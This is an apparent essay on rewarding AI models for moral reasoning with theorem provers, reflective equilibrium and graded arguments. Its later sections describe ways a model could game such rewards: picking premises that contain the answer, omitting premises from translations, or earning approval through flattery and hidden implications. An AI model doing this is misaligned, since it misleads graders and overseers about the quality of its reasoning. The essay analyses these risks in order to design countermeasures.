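Gewirth would have denied that opposed views can both pass a consistency test, since he held that anyone who acts must accept other people's rights or contradict themselves. If he was right, the test alone would rule out indifference to other people. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention a 2014 proposal by Kornai to use Gewirth's principle as a mathematical safeguard on advanced AI. But the encoded argument needs a premise that turns an agent's needs into other people's duties, and an agent can consistently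 reject that premise.

A better reply is that the argument applies to one answer at a time, and a reward that covers many answers together could favour one view over another. A model might also learn a general skill from proofs and use it on questions that no prover can settle.

### Can the premises be plain facts?

If the trouble comes from free choice of moral premises, one remedy would be to allow only premises that people can check, such as "the victim survives only if you lie". David Hume raised the classic objection in 1739. He noticed that moral writers move, without explanation, from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. Philosophers now use "Hume's Law" for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion.

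In 1960 Arthur Prior showed that the thesis that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion is false if every sentence is either descriptive or normative. "The English commonly drink tea" entails "Either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot." If the second sentence is normative, a descriptive premise has entailed a normative conclusion. If it is descriptive, then it and the descriptive premise "The English do not commonly drink tea" together entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot, which is normative.

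Logicians have since proved versions of Hume's Law that Prior's examples don't refute. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of a book by Gillian Russell, describes three. Pigden's 1989 version and Gerhard Schurz's from 1997 both show that the moral part of such a conclusion doesn't affect whether the inference is valid. The first inference about tea would still be valid if it ended "or every New Zealander ought to be praised".

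Russell's version uses the possible worlds of deontic logic. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, derives it from a general theorem about several kinds of inference. A sentence is normative if its truth can change when we change which worlds are acceptable and leave everything else alone. The proof is short:

1. Take a model in which the descriptive premises are true. Suppose that changing which worlds are acceptable can make the normative conclusion false.
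2. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after this change.
3. The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the inference is invalid.

The theorem does not apply when true premises guarantee the conclusion no matter which worlds are acceptable. Prior's first inference falls under this exception because, if tea-drinking is common, the "either–or" sentence is true regardless of what ought to happen to New Zealanders. His second inference is not a counterexample because its premises, taken together, are already normative.

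The exception also covers some less artificial cases. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that if "ought" implies "can", being unable to do a thing entails having no duty to do it. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objects that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", and concludes that Hume's Law as usually stated is false. These inferences give little guidance, however. Nobody can break an obligation to do what is necessary. "Ought implies can" is more useful, because it can clear a doctor of blame for failing to save two patients with one ventilator, but it does not settle which patient to save. The prover can also use it only if someone has built it into the logic.

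The barrier does not show that moral claims are neither true nor false. As Pigden points out, Russell's proof also covers inferences from particular cases to general laws and from the past to the future, and nobody concludes from this that general laws or predictions have no truth value. Scientists accept general laws on evidence that does not entail them, and a model might similarly learn moral principles from judgments about particular cases. But an astronomer whose theory predicts an eclipse on the wrong day can see that no eclipse occurred, whereas when a moral principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, either the principle or the judgment could be wrong.

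### Choosing premises and noticing facts

Rewarding a model for proving a given verdict encourages it to work backwards from that verdict. Lawyers do this openly. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* cites McCarty's description of a hard case, in which a lawyer or judge builds a theory that gives the result they want, then has to persuade an audience that it is better than the opponent's theory. A prover can check whether the theory gives the result, but not whether it is better than the opponent's.

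Premises can also mislead by what they leave out. The proof that lying is forbidden is valid, but it never mentions the victim, which most people would call a serious omission. Adding "the victim will die" as a premise would change nothing in SDL, and in defeasible logic it would matter only if someone had written a rule that mentions it. Someone must therefore notice that a fact is morally relevant before a prover can take it into account.

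A model could learn to notice relevant facts from pairs of cases that differ in one respect. For example, the person at the door could be a murderer in one case and an opinion pollster in the other, and people would say whether the difference changes their verdict. A solver could generate such pairs, as CUTECat does with households. The reward would teach the model something about relevance, but that information would come from the people who judged the pairs.

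### Consistency across many cases

Consistency is a stronger test when it covers many cases at once. Consider two principles about honesty:

- **The ban:** every lie is wrong.
- **The balance:** saying something is right if it does more good than harm, and wrong if it does more harm than good.

The table shows what each implies about five judgments, assuming that lying to the murderer does more good than harm.

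| Judgment | The ban | The balance |
|---|---|---|
| A pointless, harmless lie is wrong | Agrees | Leaves open |
| Lying to the murderer is wrong | Agrees | Disagrees |
| A malicious lie that does more harm than good is wrong | Agrees | Agrees |
| A white lie that does more good than harm is not wrong | Disagrees | Agrees |
| Telling a truth that does more harm than good is wrong | Leaves open | Agrees |

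Someone who takes the five cases one at a time can accept or reject each judgment, which gives 32 combinations. Each principle settles four of the five judgments and leaves one open, so it allows only two combinations. A model that must follow one of the two principles is therefore limited to 4 of the 32. If it forbids lying to the murderer and then allows a white lie, a prover will detect the inconsistency.

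Most of this reduction comes from limiting the model to two principles. If it could freely add exceptions, such as "every lie is wrong except white lies", all 32 combinations would be available again. A reward for consistency therefore also needs a limit on complexity. A program can count principles, but the count depends on the wording, since a rule with ten exceptions can be a single sentence. Kant's test had the same weakness, because people could tailor a maxim to pass it.

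### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they fit. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe it as starting from one's initial views, trying to systematize them with a few principles, and revising both where they conflict. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea to justify rules of logic, and John Rawls made it popular in ethics. Rawls allows considered judgments at every level of generality, not only about particular cases, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes.

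Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. The model scores each combination of a theory and a set of judgments on three qualities:

- **Account:** the theory implies the judgments, and the person accepts whatever the theory implies.
- **Systematicity:** the theory has few principles and many implications.
- **Faithfulness:** the person has not dropped or reversed many of their initial judgments. Adding new ones costs nothing.

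In their main examples, the total score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness. The program first finds the theory that scores best with the current judgments, then the judgments that score best with that theory, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on seven sentences without content, labelled s₁ to s₇. The two principles and five judgments about honesty have the same logical relations to one another as these sentences do, so we can use them to see what the results would mean in a moral case.

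Suppose someone starts with all five judgments in the table. They are consistent, but neither principle fits them all. The model has two equally good final states:

| | Final state with the ban | Final state with the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Pointless lie | Wrong | No judgment |
| Lie to the murderer | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Malicious lie | Wrong | Wrong |
| White lie | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Harmful truth | No judgment | Wrong |

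Random choices during the run determine which one the program reaches. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues print, it reaches the state that corresponds to the balance. It first keeps "a pointless lie is wrong" as a second principle, then drops this principle because a theory with one principle is more systematic. Finally, it drops the judgment too, because the remaining theory does not imply it. The person has stopped believing that pointless lies are wrong, although nobody gave a reason to think such lies harmless to one's character or to other people's trust.

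If someone starts with the balance and the first three judgments in the table, they contradict themselves, because the balance implies that lying to the murderer is not wrong. The program resolves the contradiction by giving up the balance and adopting the ban. The person ends up believing that white lies are wrong too, which they did not believe at the start. Beisbart and colleagues say that the final states seem better justified than the initial ones, and that this is especially evident here because a contradiction has disappeared. This is much less evident with moral content, since many people would rather keep the balance and change their mind about the murderer.

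The program usually finds a combination of theory and judgments with the highest possible score. It did so in 95% of 500 runs with random starting judgments on the same seven sentences, and in 75% of those successful runs the theory implied exactly the final judgments. When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. These results measure success by the model's own score, so they do not show that the final judgments are true.

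Someone also has to give the model the relevant sentences and the inferences between them in advance, and it cannot add new considerations. It treats all judgments as equally firm, although Beisbart and colleagues say that adding different strengths would be straightforward. They leave open whether the method, the topic or the user should determine the three weights. In their model, a critic who calls reflective equilibrium too conservative is asking for less weight on faithfulness.

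Different people may also reach different equilibria. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found that the community still had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of them.

This is a real limit, but the method still rules out a great deal. In the example about honesty, a person who starts with all five judgments can reach only two final states. Seeing those two states in a prover's output would help them understand that they cannot keep all five judgments and also have a simple theory. They would still have to decide which judgment matters more to them, or whether they need a simple theory at all.

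### Bringing premises into the open

In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) use provers in a similar back-and-forth process to interpret arguments. They call it computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation. A person writes a first version of an argument in logic and tests it with a prover and a model finder. If the conclusion does not follow, the person changes a premise, a definition or the logic and tries again. Formulas that turn out to be useful across several arguments become part of a lasting account of what the terms mean.

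Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried this on E. J. Lowe's argument for the existence of God. In the first version, the prover derived several intermediate conclusions, but Nitpick found a counterexample to the main conclusion, using three objects and two possible worlds. The argument was valid after the second round of changes, but they went through seven rounds because they also wanted a simpler argument that made better philosophical sense. A model rewarded only for validity would have received no further reward for continuing after the second round.

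The method assumes that the argument is valid and looks for an interpretation that makes it so. This is a sensible way to understand an author, but it would be risky as a reward for moral reasoning, because a model could make any argument valid, good or bad, by adding whatever premise it lacks.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore also use two tests from Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A good formula should not make intuitively bad arguments valid, and it should make as many intuitively good ones valid as possible. The formula O(¬r → k) for the doctor's duty of secrecy fails the second test, because the duty does not follow from it even when no life is at risk. To run these tests automatically, a program needs arguments that people have already labelled good or bad.

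Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also suggest a mode they call "Socratic", in which the system builds new arguments from its current theory and a person accepts or rejects them. For example, someone might accept the reasonable-sounding premise that you ought not to try to deceive anyone. A prover can derive from it that you ought not to bluff at poker or plan a surprise party. If they reject these conclusions, they learn that they do not believe the premise as stated and must find a narrower one.

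The best argument that a prover offers more than bookkeeping is that much bad moral reasoning depends on a premise people would reject if they saw what it implied. A model trained to find such implications would help people see them. The model would also learn which premises people tend to reject, which is useful information about ethics to the extent that people's reactions to cases are reliable.

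### Will skill at checkable questions carry over?

Perhaps a model that becomes very good at reasoning where answers can be checked will also reason well about ethics. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a way to use this. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay of July 2026 under a pen name, describes the plan:

1. Train several superintelligent AI systems to follow different rules of reasoning. The rules might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, for example, or in how they trade simplicity against fit with the data.
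2. See which systems do best in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Ask the best ones the philosophical questions whose answers nobody can check.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gave preregistration as an example of a rule whose value people can measure. Researchers who preregister a study state their hypothesis before they see the data. Shulman said that about half the results in prestigious journals replicate, while results from journals that accept studies based on a preregistered plan replicate about as often as they should. He would test rules for AI the same way. The set of rules should be small and simple, because a large one could contain the desired answers. Researchers should also try to train an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules, to see whether it can.

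Shulman also argues that better reasoning has improved moral views before. Some people once argued that women should be barred from certain professions because women did not want to enter them. If that had been true, the bar would have been unnecessary. Other arguments against women's rights rested on false predictions about the effects on society. A good reasoner would reject these arguments without special moral insight. But someone who held as a basic principle that women ought to stay at home would have a consistent position, and neither logic nor forecasting would refute it.

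Bentham's Bulldog raises this doubt about the plan. The right way to reason about checkable questions might differ from the right way to reason about ethics, and careful reflection might make a person's beliefs coherent but still wrong if they started from the wrong intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog also considers the objection that an AI that cannot feel pain might not see why pain is bad, and replies that models trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions about it. The essay's estimate is about a 60% chance that the world could, in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

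The equal-reward problem can also return at the level of the rules. Suppose two sets of rules are identical except in ethics, where one gives priority to judgments about cases and the other to general principles. They will earn the same reward in mathematics, science and forecasting because they will give the same answers, but they will disagree about the murderer at the door. Shulman's preference for simple rules might help, because one rule for every subject is simpler than a separate rule for ethics. A natural candidate is "give up a theory that conflicts with many observations", but to apply it to ethics, someone has to decide whether a moral judgment counts as an observation.

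Commenting on the essay on the website of its publisher, the research organisation Forethought, one reader argued that people should use careful reasoning to correct for differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects. Someone suggested in reply that the systems should also be required to give the right answers to philosophical questions where people are already confident. The reader thought this was an improvement but not enough, because people should also ask whether the rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Both suggestions bring human moral and philosophical judgment back into a plan that was meant to rely on it less.

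The results described so far are only weak evidence about transfer. The model trained on legal programs became better at answering immigration appeals without a program, but no better at stating baggage fees that way. Even the improvement was within the same body of rules. Bentham's Bulldog had the impression in July 2026 that models answered philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. This is one writer's rough measure, and it does not distinguish between what the models learned from checkable questions and what they learned by reading philosophy.

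### Rewarding persuasion

Another approach is to have people grade moral arguments directly. In a version Bentham's Bulldog describes, philosophers grade a model on the quality of its reasoning, not on whether they agree with its conclusions. Once the model is better than they are, it grades the next model, and so on. This assumes that graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, which a commenter at Forethought said was not at all obvious.

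A grader can reward only what seems good to them. If a confident tone, a flattering example or a convenient comparison makes an argument seem better, training will encourage it, even if the argument is unsound. People have found many incompatible philosophies convincing, so a high grade is limited evidence of truth. The danger increases with each successive model, because each learns to satisfy the one before it and nobody checks the result against anything else. Bentham's Bulldog suggests comparing several independently trained models and trusting them where they agree. That would expose errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all of them learned from the same human writing.

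Tone and flattery don't affect a prover's verdict. But once people have to approve the premises, a model can earn approval by choosing premises that sound good and hiding what they imply. "You ought not to try to deceive anyone" would probably get a high grade from a reader who had not thought about deceiving a murderer or planning a surprise party. To guard against this, a second system could derive the premise's most awkward consequences, and readers would be asked for approval only after seeing them. The second system could be rewarded for consequences that make readers withdraw their approval, provided that a prover confirms each one follows. It could still earn that reward by describing a harmless consequence in alarming words, so readers would need to see the premise and the consequence in plain language.

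### Four possible rewards

A prover could reward several activities besides proving a verdict. The table compares four.

| Reward for | What it certifies | How a model could game it | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid step | The conclusion follows from the premises | Choose premises that contain the answer | Accepting the premises and the logic |
| A counterexample | The conclusion does not follow from the formulas | Leave something out of the translation | Deciding whether the translation is fair |
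| A hidden premise | The argument fails without the premise and works with it | Restate the gap as a premise | Deciding whether the author relies on it and whether it is true |
| Consistency with fixed judgments | The theory contradicts none of the judgments | Say very little, or list the judgments as principles | Choosing the judgments and their weight |

If people fix the premises in advance, a model can no longer choose ones that suit it. The reward then tests whether the model can apply a given set of rules, as in the training on tax and baggage fees. This is valuable wherever the rules are settled, but whoever writes the rules still has to choose them.

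Rewarding a model for finding counterexamples encourages it to look for mistakes, which makes it less likely to defend a verdict no matter what. But suppose the model translates an argument against lying into logic and omits the premise that anyone who lies tries to deceive. It can then describe a case where you lie without trying to deceive anyone. This counterexample is formally correct but useless, since everyone accepts the missing premise. A different person or model should therefore write the translation. Someone also has to choose the arguments, or the model will collect easy rewards by refuting bad ones.

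*Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) describes how tools like Sledgehammer can find a small set of premises that is enough to prove a conclusion, and how they help identify both missing premises and idle ones, which the proof does not need. Idle premises are easier to find, because a program can delete each premise in turn to find them all, including the unused one in the encoding of Gewirth's argument.

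It is harder to design a good reward for supplying missing premises. For any argument, the weakest premise that closes the gap is "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". A reward for weak premises would always favor this one, although it is uninformative. A reward for general premises could instead favor one that is too strong, like the premise in the Gewirth encoding that made everything possible obligatory. A person has to judge which general principle the author had in mind, and a model trained on those judgments might become good at identifying it.

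**Fixed judgments.** This reward needs a penalty for failing to cover the judgments, because an empty theory contradicts none of them. It also needs a penalty for complexity, or a model could repeat the judgments as its theory. Beisbart and colleagues' score includes both penalties, so it could be a starting point. Another safeguard is to withhold some judgments and reward the model for predicting them, since it cannot copy judgments it has not seen.

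Of the four, this reward comes closest to teaching moral content, because it can be higher for one consistent view than for another. If the fixed judgments include "lying to the murderer is not wrong", the two proofs about the murderer at the door no longer receive the same reward. But that judgment comes from the people who supplied it, and the prover would enforce their mistakes as strictly as their insights. If researchers in 1800 had taken their fixed judgments from slave owners, a model would have lost reward for concluding that slavery was wrong.
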